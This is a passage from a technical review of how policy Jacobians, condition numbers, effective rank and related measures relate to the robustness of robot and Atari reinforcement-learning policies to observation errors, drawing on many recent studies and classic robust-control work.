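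The training method adds another complication, because it includes noise in the observations and actions. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, show that noise can itself act as a Frobenius penalty. Suppose a network learns to copy actions with a loss of half the squared error, and each input has random noise between −δ and δ. If the network already copies the actions well and the noise is small, the noise adds about

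(δ²/6)‖J‖_F²

to the average loss. Reinforcement learning uses a different loss, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to RobustVLA or to the noise that Rudin and colleagues added when training walking robots. But noise may well reduce the Jacobian in those cases too.

Zhang and colleagues removed each of RobustVLA's two penalties in turn, and the success rate fell each time. That test combined rotated images with noisy actions, so it doesn't show how much the Jacobian penalty helps against observation errors alone. With unaltered images and mild action noise, RobustVLA succeeded in 88.5% of attempts and RIPT-VLA in 84.7%. The paper's tables don't give success rates without any perturbation, so it's unknown whether RobustVLA performs worse under normal conditions.

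Park and Lee measured success without added noise on 51 simulated manipulation tasks. Training with noisy inputs improved the average success rate for four of six types of policy and reduced it for the other two, with changes between −3.1 and +3.2 percentage points. Each policy planned 20 steps at a time. When Park and Lee applied the extra loss only to the last ten steps, leaving the first ten free for corrections, all six types improved by 6.7 to 11.8 points. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since they come from the best noise setting for each task.

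### Entropy bonuses

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) studied a less direct influence on the size of the Jacobian, an entropy bonus that rewards a policy for choosing more random actions during training. They trained PPO policies to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with ten policies at each of five bonus levels. The bonus faded to zero after a quarter of the training. They trained all the policies on clean observations, then tested them with random noise.

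They measured robustness by the excess risk, which is the increase in total cost caused by the noise, and divided it by the cost without noise. This ratio fell as the bonus increased for the Lorenz system. For the other system, it fell at first but rose at the highest bonus.

The product of the norms of the network's layers followed a similar pattern in both systems, including the reversal. When the norm is the largest singular value, this product is an upper bound on the policy's gain, so the result fits the explanation based on size. But the result is a correlation across only five bonus levels, and the bound can be loose. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues didn't calculate the input-output Jacobian.

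They also found that the more robust policies had lower Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of actions depends on the network's weights. For a Gaussian policy, it is inversely proportional to the variance of the actions. If the entropy bonus left the actions more spread out at the end of training, the Fisher information could fall without the average action becoming any less sensitive.

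A policy can also have a lower excess-risk ratio because it performs worse on clean observations. If noise raises one policy's cost from 100 to 150 and another's from 200 to 250, the second has half the relative excess risk, but it is worse with or without noise.

### An experiment to separate size from κ

To test κ on its own, one would need policies with the same Frobenius norm and the same clean reward but different condition numbers. For the Go1, three groups of policies with a Frobenius norm of 10 could look like this:

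| Group | Singular values | κ | Root-mean-square gain | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | twelve of 2.89 | 1 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| One weak direction | eleven of 3.02, one of 0.003 | 1,000 | 1.44 | 3.02 |
| Six weak directions | six of 4.08, six of 0.004 | 1,000 | 1.44 | 4.08 |

If a high κ itself makes policies brittle, the second and third groups should both lose clearly more reward than the first, even under random noise. If the size of the Jacobian matters instead, all three should lose about the same under random noise, but under worst-case perturbations the third should do somewhat worse than the first two, which should still be close. The second group is the most informative because it differs from the first almost only in κ.

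The linear policies of Xie and colleagues would be a convenient place to start, because one can edit the singular values of K directly, then hold them fixed while retraining the policy. For an ordinary network, a training penalty could push the singular values towards the chosen list. The penalty requires the full Jacobian, but computing it is manageable for twelve outputs.

Matching the clean reward may be the hardest part. A robot might need all twelve directions to walk well, in which case the third group would fail even without added noise. Ahn and colleagues used only policies within 10% of each target when they compared methods at equal smoothness, and the same rule could work for clean reward. The experiment would also need many training runs. Ahn and colleagues' ten runs of ordinary PPO on Hopper gave an average reward with a 95% interval of ±26%, and narrowing that to ±8% would take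 about a hundred runs.

The random noise should have the same size in every standardised reading and be small enough for the Jacobian to describe the response. For the worst case, one can search at each step for the fixed-length perturbation that changes the action most, as Barbara and colleagues did. The experiment should measure action changes as well as reward, because the matching has failed if the groups' actions don't change equally under random noise. Each group should also include policies that are sensitive to different combinations of readings, since an error in body tilt may do more harm than an equally large error in the speed of one knee.

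## Uneven sensitivity in robot policies

Two 2026 studies examined the Jacobians of robot policies. In one, walking robots moved more smoothly when their policies responded more evenly across directions. In the other, policies for a robot arm succeeded more often when training made them insensitive to more of the observation. These results can both be true, because a policy can respond evenly in the directions that control its actions and not respond in the others. However, neither κ nor any other summary of the singular values shows whether a policy is responding to the right parts of the observation.

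### Effective rank

The study of walking robots measured evenness by effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its nonzero singular values, so a value of one billionth counts as much as a value of ten. Effective rank gives small values less weight. To compute it, divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares p₁, …, p_m, and then take

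erank(J) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. For the example matrix A, with singular values 10 and 0.1, the shares are 0.990 and 0.0099, the entropy is 0.056, and the effective rank is 1.06. The table compares this effective rank with those of other Jacobians from earlier sections.

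| Singular values | κ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 100 | 1.06 |
| 7.07 and 7.07 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 and 0.001 | 100 | 1.06 |
| eleven of 1, one of 0.001 | 1,000 | 11.0 |
| one of 1, eleven of 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.09 |

With two outputs, κ determines the effective rank and vice versa. With twelve, effective rank describes the singular values as a group better than κ does, as the last two rows show. But like κ, it does not depend on scale, so it is the same in the first and third rows.

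### Walking robots

Tommaselli and colleagues compared plain networks with SimBa, a design that normalises its inputs and has residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output. They trained 15 policies of each design to make a simulated Spot robot walk on flat ground. The average effective rank over all states was almost the same for both designs, 9.77 for SimBa and 9.85 for the plain networks.

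The designs did differ in the foot-contact comparison described earlier. The effective rank was higher with at most one foot down than with at least three, by 1.36 for SimBa but only 0.11 for the plain networks. Every SimBa policy had a larger difference than every plain one. The gap between designs was about as large when comparing only the two network sizes with the most similar numbers of weights, and it had appeared by a quarter of the way through training. Tommaselli and colleagues suggest that SimBa has enough spare capacity to learn a separate response for each phase of the step.

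This difference between the designs is clear, but its meaning is less clear. It was not statistically significant in raw units. Opposite responses also cancel when the Jacobians are averaged, so a higher rank could mean that a policy responds more consistently from state to state, rather than more evenly in each state.

### Rank and jitter

The same study links effective rank to jitter, which it defines as the share of joint movement energy above 10 Hz. Across ten policies trained in a more realistic simulation of Spot, the rank correlation between effective rank and jitter was −0.65, so policies with a higher effective rank tended to produce smoother movement.

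The ten policies were five plain networks and five SimBa networks of different sizes. The correlation between effective rank and jitter was −0.10 within the plain group and +0.40 within the SimBa group. Every SimBa policy had a higher effective rank than every plain one. If every SimBa policy had also had less jitter than every plain one, the overall correlation would have averaged −0.76 even if rank and jitter were unrelated within each group. The result is therefore closer to a single comparison between two designs than to ten independent pieces of evidence.

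Part of the difference in rank behind this correlation may also come from the units used. The ranks came from training logs, which used normalised units for SimBa and raw units for the plain networks. On the flat-ground task, the logged ranks averaged about 9.4 for SimBa and 8.0 for plain networks of the sizes used in the foot-contact comparison, but that gap disappeared in the comparison with shared units.

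Tommaselli and colleagues also ran five policies of each design on a real Spot. SimBa again had less jitter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In simulation, the plain networks had 2.23 times as much jitter as SimBa, but only 1.43 times as much without the smallest plain network.

Their last experiment doubled the number of passes PPO makes over each batch of experience, from five to ten, which is known to make training unstable. The table compares the largest plain network with the SimBa network closest to it in size, after about 1,000 training iterations.

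| Network | Passes | Effective rank, all states | Difference by foot contact | Gait reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 9.17 | 0.03 | 8.45 |
| Plain | 10 | 9.26 | 1.24 | 7.35 |
| SimBa | 5 | 9.92 | 1.34 | 8.12 |
| SimBa | 10 | 10.10 | 1.23 | 8.05 |

Over-training gave the plain network a difference between phases similar to SimBa's, but its gait reward fell by 13%. A large difference is therefore not a reliable sign of a good policy. Tommaselli and colleagues advise against trying to maximise effective rank and recommend considering it alongside reward, tracking error and smoothness.

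None of this tests how the policies respond to wrong observations. Jitter could be a symptom of sensitivity to noise, since noisy readings make the joints shake, but the amount of shaking depends on the gain, which effective rank does not measure. Tommaselli and colleagues suspect that SimBa is smoother because its design favours slowly varying functions. Such functions tend to have small Jacobians, so the smoother motion may have more to do with the size of the Jacobian than with the evenness of its singular values. Comparing the Frobenius norms of the ten policies' Jacobians would help settle this.

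### Changes that a policy should ignore

A policy that picks up a block should respond to the block's position but not to the colour of the table. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) describes this in terms of an expert demonstrating the task, whose actions don't depend on irrelevant readings. The columns for those readings in the expert's Jacobian are therefore zero, and changes in those readings lie in the Jacobian's null space.

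A network that copies the expert may not learn the expert's null space. Parekh and colleagues give an example with two readings, s₁ and s₂, where the expert uses only s₁ but s₂ is always nearly equal to it. Suppose s₁ is the position of a block and s₂ is the position of a cup that stood beside the block in every demonstration. A policy that follows s₁ and one that follows the average of s₁ and s₂ will copy the expert almost equally well. Their Jacobians are [1, 0] and [0.5, 0.5]. If someone moves the cup by 10 cm, the first policy still reaches for the block, but the second misses by 5 cm.

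κ is 1 for both policies, because each has one output. The squared Frobenius norm is 1 for the good policy and 0.5 for the bad one, so a penalty on the norm would favour the bad one. Spreading the response over several correlated readings is a sensible way to average out independent sensor noise, but it makes the policy depend on objects that have nothing to do with the task.

### A shared null space

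Christie and colleagues developed inner product regularisation, a training penalty that doesn't require anyone to label the irrelevant readings. It relies on the assumption that if a policy ignores a change in one state, it should usually ignore the same change in similar states.

The method starts by choosing a matrix M that sets how much an error in each action matters. This is normally the identity matrix. The squared size of the action change Jδ is then

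(Jδ)ᵀM(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀMJ)δ.

The matrix JᵀMJ has one row and one column per observation entry. If M is the identity, its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of J, plus n − m zeros. With the same M and J equal to the matrix A, JᵀMJ is diag(100, 0.01, 0).

The next step is to average JᵀMJ over a group of states. Because squared responses can't cancel, a direction has an eigenvalue of zero in the average only if the policy ignores it in every state of the group. For example, compare two policies with three readings and two outputs, each in two states:

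| | J in state 1 | J in state 2 | Average of JᵀJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent policy | [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]] | [[1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]] | diag(1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Consistent policy | [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]] | [[0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0]] | diag(1, 1, 0) |

In the inconsistent policy, the third reading has no effect on the action in one state and the second has no effect in the other, so every reading affects the action in at least one state. The consistent policy uses the first two readings differently in the two states, but the third has no effect in either. All four Jacobians have a κ of 1 and an effective rank of 2, so computing these values for each state separately would not distinguish the two policies.

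The penalty is the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues of the average, divided by the sum of all n. It is 0.5/2 = 25% for the inconsistent policy and zero for the consistent one. Because of the division, shrinking the whole Jacobian does not lower the penalty.

Christie and colleagues average over groups of eight states in which the policy already responds to similar directions, because what is relevant can change during a task. For example, a robot stacking one cube on another can ignore the second cube until it has picked up the first. For policies that produce a probability distribution over actions, they replace JᵀMJ with the Fisher information, which measures how fast that distribution changes with the observation.

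The penalty does not push κ up or down. A policy whose Jacobian is A in every state has a κ of 100, and one whose Jacobian is B in every state has a κ of 1, but both have a penalty of zero. The penalty also doesn't measure relevance, so a policy that responded to an irrelevant banana in the same way everywhere would not be penalised. The demonstrations have to show what is relevant, for example by including scenes where the banana is in different places but the expert does the same thing.

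### Tests with irrelevant objects

The first tests used a simulated point that had to reach a goal. Eight readings gave the positions of the point and the goal, and Christie and colleagues added up to 24 irrelevant ones. With ordinary imitation learning, the average final distance from the goal rose from 0.5 to 7.4 as they added readings. With the new penalty, it rose only from 0.2 to 0.9. At every number of readings, penalties on the Frobenius norm and on the sum of the singular values did worse than no penalty.

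In a version of this task with 16 readings, the policies trained with the new penalty had Jacobians with a Frobenius norm at least as large as that of the policies trained without it, so a smaller overall response can't explain why they did better. This is an exception to the pattern in the previous section, where methods that made policies more robust mostly did so by limiting the gain.

They then trained policies to land a simulated drone. In one test, the position of a false target was correlated with that of the real one during training but not afterwards. In another, a nonlinear transformation mixed relevant and irrelevant information in every reading. A third added the positions of three other drones. The table gives success rates in percent for networks that output one action and for diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

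| Test | Policy | Ordinary imitation | Inner product penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False target | Single action | 77.0 | 88.4 |
| False target | Diffusion | 59.4 | 76.6 |
| Mixed readings | Single action | 76.8 | 86.4 |
| Mixed readings | Diffusion | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Three other drones | Diffusion | 82.2 | 80.9 |

The penalty helped in three of these five cases and made little difference in the other two. With mixed readings, the single-action policies trained with norm penalties landed successfully in less than 8% of attempts. Those penalties were probably too strong for this task, because a weak enough penalty would give almost the same result as ordinary imitation. The comparison is good evidence that norm penalties can do serious harm, but not that they fail at every strength.

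The most convincing test was on a real robot arm that closed a coffee maker, stacked cubes and pushed a pot. A camera system estimated the objects' positions. In some trials an apple, an orange and a banana were also present, and the policy received their positions as additional input. The table shows success rates in percent over 60 trials per entry.

| Objects to ignore | Ordinary imitation | Penalty on sum of singular values | Inner product penalty |
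|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Three | 18.3 | 18.3 | 56.7 |

The inner product penalty tripled the success rate when there were irrelevant objects to ignore, and made almost no difference otherwise. The measured change in sensitivity was much smaller. When Christie and colleagues moved a piece of fruit by 1 cm in the policy's input, the arm's planned position changed by 15% to 19% less than with ordinary imitation. The policy's response to the task objects stayed within 13% of the original. Perhaps the fruit was often much more than 1 cm from anywhere it had been in training, so a local measurement would miss most of the effect.

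These results are about changes in the scene. Christie and colleagues tested sensor errors separately by adding random noise to all object positions while the arm closed the coffee maker with the fruit present. With 1 mm of noise, the arm succeeded in five of ten trials with the inner product penalty and two of ten without it. With 1.5 mm, it succeeded in four trials with the penalty and one without it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. At 2 mm, the policy with the penalty failed.

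The method probably helped less here because much of the noise was in the positions of objects that the arm had to respond to. A policy can't ignore errors in these positions without also ignoring real changes in them. The method also made training take five to six and a half times as long in the simulations that were timed.

### Sensitivity object by object

If the readings are grouped by object, splitting the Jacobian's columns into the same groups shows how much of the response comes from each object. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* does this for simulated robot arms that move cubes to target positions.

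The paper is about policies that learn from recorded behaviour to reach any goal they are given. When the goals in training are far in the future, these policies become less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state. This is because a distant goal does little to narrow down the next action. For example, a robot can put three cubes in their places in six different orders, so the final arrangement doesn't determine which cube it should pick up first.

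To counter this, the researchers trained a second policy on nearby goals only. They then trained the main policy to match the second policy's actions and its Jacobian with respect to the state. Without Jacobian matching, the main policy's sensitivity was spread over all three cubes, and it failed at the first one. With matching, most of its sensitivity was to the cube the robot was handling, and the robot moved all three.

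A policy that fails early sees different states from one that succeeds, so the researchers measured both policies again along the same scripted, successful path. The policy trained with matching became more sensitive to the right cube as the arm approached it. The other policy's sensitivity changed only after the arm grasped the cube.

They also tested policies on moving a single cube, with the others as distractions. The table gives success rates in percent, including those for a norm penalty on the absolute sizes of the Jacobian's entries.

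| Cubes in the scene | No Jacobian term | Norm penalty | Jacobian matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 81 | 78 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 | 74 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 35 |

The norm penalty worked well with one distracting cube but hardly at all with two or three. Matching worked much better, probably because it can preserve the response to the relevant cube. Matching may also have helped in other ways, since it made the policies more sensitive to the goal. Like most of the tests on the arm, these experiments did not add noise to the observations.

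### Which directions carry the gain

Take a policy that reads a coffee machine's position along two axes and a banana's position along one. Two possible Jacobians are

[[5, 0, 0], [0, 5, 0]] and [[5, 0, 0], [0, 0, 5]].

Both Jacobians have singular values of 5 and 5, a κ of 1, an effective rank of 2 and a Frobenius norm of 7.07. A policy with the first Jacobian follows the machine and ignores the banana. A policy with the second ignores half of the machine's position and moves when someone moves the banana. No formula that uses only the singular values can distinguish these policies, because they differ in the input directions that correspond to those values.

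The first Jacobian also shows how the studies of walking robots and robot arms are compatible. It is perfectly even over the two directions that control the action, which is the evenness κ and effective rank measure, but as uneven as possible over all three inputs, because the policy doesn't respond to the third. Evenness in the controlling directions can make a robot easier to steer, which is different from making it cope better with bad observations. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), for instance, finds new movements for humanoid robots by varying a command inside the controller, and corrects for unequal singular values that would leave some joint combinations almost unexplored.

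A low gain in a relevant direction can be as harmful as a high gain in an irrelevant one. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* trained diffusion policies to pick up a can, with increasing levels of noise in its observed position. The policies trained with the most noise responded less than a tenth as strongly to the can's position as those trained without noise. Even when given the can's exact position, they succeeded only 22% of the time, compared with 100% for the policies trained without noise. The weaker response may not be the cause, because the training noise could have hurt the policies in other ways.

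In another task in the same paper, a nut's starting position varied a lot along one axis and by only about a millimetre along another. Training with noise reduced the policy's response along the two axes to 38% and 37% of the original. An ideal learner would have almost stopped responding along the second axis, where the noisy reading contained very little information. Adding noise, like penalising the norm, therefore may not be enough to teach a policy which readings to ignore.

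For a policy with labelled readings, the Frobenius norms of the relevant and irrelevant columns would be easy to report separately. In the banana example, the norms are 7.07 and 0 for the first Jacobian, and 5 and 5 for the second. Separating them is less useful for a walking robot like the Go1, where all 48 readings probably matter at some point in the step.

No pixel in a camera image is always irrelevant, because any pixel may show the target object. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) instead compares pairs of images in which the lighting, surfaces or background objects differ but the correct action is the same. The difference between the policy's actions on the two images measures its sensitivity to things it should ignore. This comparison requires no derivatives and works for changes too large for the Jacobian to describe.

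## From a changed action to a lost reward

The Jacobian of a robot's policy describes how much the action changes when one observation is slightly wrong. The lost reward also depends on how the changed action affects the robot and whether later actions correct for it. A large change in the action can therefore be harmless, and a tiny one can make the robot fall if its effects grow over time.

### Errors in a feedback loop

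Control is closed-loop if the controller chooses each action from a fresh observation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines such a loop as stable if trajectories that start near a target state stay near it. The simplest case is linear. Let x be the difference between the robot's state and its target, u the action and δ the observation perturbation, and suppose that

x′ = Fx + Gu and u = K(x + δ).

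Here x′ is the state one step later, F describes how the state changes without any action, G describes what the action adds, and K is the policy's Jacobian. Substituting u gives

x′ = (F + GK)x + GKδ.

The error changes the action by Kδ and the state by GKδ. Each later step multiplies this change in state by F + GK, so after t more steps it is (F + GK)ᵗGKδ. The condition number of K describes only one of the matrices involved.

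One example has F = diag(0.5, 1.09), G = diag(0.05, 1) and K = diag(−10, −0.1). K has singular values of 10 and 0.1, so κ = 100, the same as for the matrix A. Without control, the second state variable would grow by 9% a step, and the policy is only just strong enough to stop this growth. The table shows the effects of an error of 0.01 in each reading.

| | Error in reading 1 | Error in reading 2 |
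|---|---|---|
| Change in the action | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Change in the state one step later | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Part of that change left after another step | none | 99% |
| Eventual displacement if the error persists | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The policy is a hundred times more sensitive to reading 1 than to reading 2, but the resulting change in action hardly moves the robot, and the next action removes the displacement. A persistent error in reading 2 moves the robot twenty times as far as one in reading 1. If the penalty is the squared distance from the target, the penalty for the error in reading 2 is 400 times as large. An adversary who looked for the perturbation that changes the action most would choose reading 1, where an error does little harm.

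The lost reward also depends on the type of error. When errors are random and independent at every step, errors in reading 2 reduce the reward only about twice as much as errors in reading 1, because most of the errors in reading 2 cancel before they can build up.

Lowering the gain doesn't always reduce the eventual displacement. Raising the second gain from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the action five times as sensitive to reading 2, but it cuts the displacement from 0.1 to 0.012 because the policy also corrects the drift more strongly. If the second entry of F were 0.5 instead of 1.09, the same increase in gain would triple the displacement, from 0.0017 to 0.005. In both cases κ falls from 100 to 20.

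A policy's own mistakes can build up in the same way. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors in copying an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies policies that carry out several planned actions before using a new observation, which interrupts the feedback from past errors to later actions.

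### Chaotic trajectories

Most simulated robots are not linear, but one can still measure whether small differences grow. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) changed the starting states of simulated robots by 0.0001 and measured how fast the trajectories separated, using the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. After t steps, a small difference d becomes about d·exp(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and, if λ is positive, grows until it is as large as the robot's normal range of movement allows. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ as the time after which predictions become practically meaningless.

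Young and Pugeault tested policies from three training algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven tasks. A controller that did nothing had an exponent of zero on every task. On the three simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones. On the four tasks with a walker or a running cheetah, all three algorithms had positive exponents. In one example, changing a walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees produced a clearly different trajectory after 50 steps and a noticeably different total reward.

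These experiments changed the true state rather than the observation, but a single wrong observation also changes the next state, through the action, and the error then grows in the same way. In a chaotic loop, the policy's gain at that one observation may therefore matter little. Dreamer's walking policy had an exponent λ of 0.16, so a difference doubles about every 4.3 steps. With the same λ, halving the gain would delay the trajectories' separation by about four steps, and making it a hundred times smaller would delay it by about 29 steps in an episode of 1,000.

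Chaos also doesn't have to reduce reward much. Dreamer earned 973 out of a possible 1,000 on the task of keeping the walker upright, where its exponent was highest. Two copies of a robot can stand or walk equally well while moving their legs at different times.

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault used Dreamer's learned model of the environment to predict three possible futures and penalised the spread between them. They then tested the policies with random noise added to every observation. The arrows show the change from ordinary Dreamer to Dreamer with the penalty.

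| Task | Reward without noise | Exponent | Reward under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 | better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 | better |
| Walker Stand | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 | similar |
| Walker Walk | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 | better |
| Walker Run | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 | better |
| Cheetah Run | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 | similar |

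The penalty helped on four of the six tasks, but the change in the exponent poorly predicts which four. The exponent fell most on Walker Stand, where the penalty had no clear benefit under noise. Cartpole Swingup improved even though its exponent rose. Some of this could be chance, since each task had only three training runs.

In a follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) argue that ordinary rewards leave parts of the robot's state free to diverge. They fine-tuned each trained policy to follow its own best recorded run in every observed dimension. For SAC, this cut the exponents by a factor of 8 to 56 with little or no loss of reward. The results for PPO were mixed. Its humanoid policies had low exponents even before fine-tuning, but the one trained to walk earned only 28 points, compared with 920 for SAC. Its exponents may have been low because the robot was lying on the floor, where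 its state is probably very predictable.

### A small gain and a lasting error

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, the November 2026 study of robot arms described earlier, measured both the immediate and eventual effects of a wrong reading. Diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise to pick up a can had a gain ratio α of 0.25, meaning they kept a quarter of their response to the can's observed position. A 10 mm error in that position should therefore shift the immediate action only as much as a 2.5 mm error would without noise training.

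The error has a larger effect over a whole episode. In the demonstrations, a person steers the arm towards the can, so the arm's position gives a clue to where the can is. Noise training makes the policy rely more on this clue and less on the noisy reading. But once the policy is steering, the arm's position reflects the policy's earlier mistakes. In a simple model, the arm's aim moves a quarter of the way from its previous value to the reading at each step. If the reading is always off by 10 mm, the aim is off by 2.5 mm after one step, 4.4 mm after two and 9 mm after eight.

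To test this, the study offset the reading by 10 mm throughout an episode and recorded where the arm was when the gripper closed. For all 15 policies that passed the study's checks, the error moved the arm farther than expected from α. For eight of them, it moved the arm at least 80% as far as it did with a policy trained without noise.

For the diffusion policies picking up the can, success with exact readings fell steadily as the training noise increased:

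| Noise in training | Gain ratio α | Success with exact readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

A curve fitted to the other four rows used α to predict success at 9 and 18 mm to within three percentage points, before the robot had attempted the task with those policies. That makes α useful for forecasting, but a curve based on the amount of training noise predicted success equally well, so the cause remains unclear. When every reading had fresh 12 mm errors, no noise-trained group of diffusion policies did better on average than the diffusion policies trained on exact readings.

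### The margin between two actions

A game-playing policy's choice of button changes only when an observation error overcomes the margin between the scores. To first order, the shortest perturbation that makes button b overtake the best button, a, has length

(z_a − z_b) / ‖J_a − J_b‖,

where z_a and z_b are the scores and J_a and J_b are the corresponding rows of the Jacobian. The margin on top matters as much as the gain below. With a margin of 1 and a denominator of 10, the length is 0.1. With a margin of 0.01 and a denominator of 1, it is only 0.01, so the policy with the lower gain is easier to disturb.

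In many game-playing agents, the scores are predicted returns. If the predictions are accurate, pressing b once instead of a and then continuing as usual lowers the expected return by exactly z_a − z_b. The choices that are easiest to change therefore tend to be the ones where a change lowers the return least. An adversary can still lower the return a lot by causing a small mistake at every step, and the predictions may be wrong.

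Some training methods target the margin directly. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) describes the penalty that Zhang, Chen and colleagues use in SA-DDQN. The method searches for the allowed perturbation that most helps another action overtake the original best one, and penalizes the agent unless the original action stays ahead by a set amount.

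### Directions that cost reward

A changed action may be harmless, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) defines sensitivity by lost reward. A direction v is high-sensitivity if, for some step size ε, adding εv to every observation greatly reduces the expected return, while a random perturbation of the same length has almost no effect. For a linear policy, Korkmaz proves that under certain conditions the weight vector of an action that lowers the return is such a direction. That vector is a row of the Jacobian, but it need not point in the direction of the largest singular value.

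Korkmaz looked for a small perturbation that changed an Atari agent's action in one frame, scaled it to a fixed length and added it to every frame of another episode. The table gives the percentage of the possible score that the agent lost under each perturbation, averaged over ten episodes. A loss of 100 means the agent did as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action.

| Game | Random noise | New perturbation for each frame | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, from another game |
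|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 8 | 65 | 76 | 50 |
| Road Runner | 3 | 82 | 96 | 82 |
| James Bond | 4 | 10 | 61 | 91 |
| Crazy Climber | 5 | 75 | 98 | 99 |
| Time Pilot | 3 | 82 | 52 | 31 |
| Pong | 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

In James Bond, recomputing the perturbation for each frame lowered the agent's score by only 10%, because it led to a different wrong action each time. A fixed perturbation did more harm, as a steady error did in the linear example. It kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles.

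Perturbations transferred fairly reliably between states of the same game, but the evidence that they transfer between games is weaker. When Korkmaz used another search method, perturbations from a different game still reduced reward by over 90% in Road Runner and Pong, but by less than 4% in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot. Korkmaz attributes the transfer to fragile features that agents learn in several games. The similar networks and image formats may also contribute.

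Adversarial training didn't remove this sensitivity. SA-DDQN agents, which are trained this way, lost 40% of the possible score in Road Runner, 76% in Bank Heist and 100% in Pong under perturbations computed on ordinary agents, but 2% to 6% under random noise. Korkmaz concluded that both kinds of agent are sensitive in the same directions.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached a different conclusion after combining the gradients from many states to find each agent's main sensitive direction. In adversarially trained agents, these directions were concentrated in different parts of the image than in ordinary agents. The adversarially trained agents' sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next in two of the three games compared. These results are compatible with those of the earlier study, which measured lost reward rather than gradients,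 because a perturbation can greatly reduce an agent's reward without lying along its most sensitive direction.

Korkmaz's 2023 study used changes that require no knowledge of the agent, such as rotating the image by 1.4 degrees or shifting it by one pixel. In Bank Heist, either change made both ordinary and SA-DDQN agents lose nearly their whole score. Korkmaz argues that ordinary agents are more robust to such changes than adversarially trained ones. The best support comes from tests at varying strengths, where some small increases in brightness ruined an adversarially trained agent's score but hardly affected an ordinary agent's. There were exceptions, such as blurring Bank Heist's images, which lowered the ordinary agent's score by 98% but hardly changed the SA-DDQN agent's.

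*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that these transformations produce images unlike those in the normal game. The transformations are also a poor test of the Jacobian, because even a one-pixel shift can change many pixel values by large amounts.

### Ill-conditioned controllers

In the 1980s, control engineers found a link between condition numbers and robustness to errors in carrying out actions, not errors in observations. *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) studies a distillation column that separates a liquid into two products. The controller adjusts two flows to control the purity of both products. Raising one flow and lowering the other has a large effect, while raising both together has very little. The matrix relating the flows to the product compositions has a condition number of 142.

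When a controller based on the inverse of this matrix needs to use the weak direction, it compensates by making large, nearly equal changes to both flows. If it requests 35 more units of each, but one flow rises by 20% more than requested and the other by 20% less, the actual changes are 42 and 28. The unintended difference of 14 units has a large effect on the products. In a simulation with 20% errors, the compositions moved by about six times the requested change before settling. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, had already reported that controllers of this type are very sensitive to such errors, unlike simpler ones that pair each flow with one product.

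Skogestad and Havre (1996), in *The Use of RGA and Condition Number as Robustness Measures*, give a bound for actuator errors:

‖S′‖ ≤ κ(K)‖S‖ / (1 − w‖T‖).

K is the controller. ‖S‖ is the loop's maximum amplification of a disturbance at a given frequency with perfect actuators, and ‖S′‖ is the maximum when the actuators have relative errors of at most w. T describes the correction that the loop feeds back in response to an actuator error. The bound requires w‖T‖ to be below 1. A similar bound uses the condition number of the plant, the system under control, instead of the controller's.

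For a linear policy, κ(K) is the condition number of the policy's Jacobian. It appears in the bound because the proof multiplies by both K and its inverse, and the product of their norms is κ(K). The bound therefore holds only if K is invertible, and the K of a policy with 48 inputs and 12 outputs isn't.

For errors at the plant's output, which include faulty measuring devices, Skogestad and Havre's bound has no condition number:

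‖S′‖ ≤ ‖S‖ / (1 − w‖T‖),

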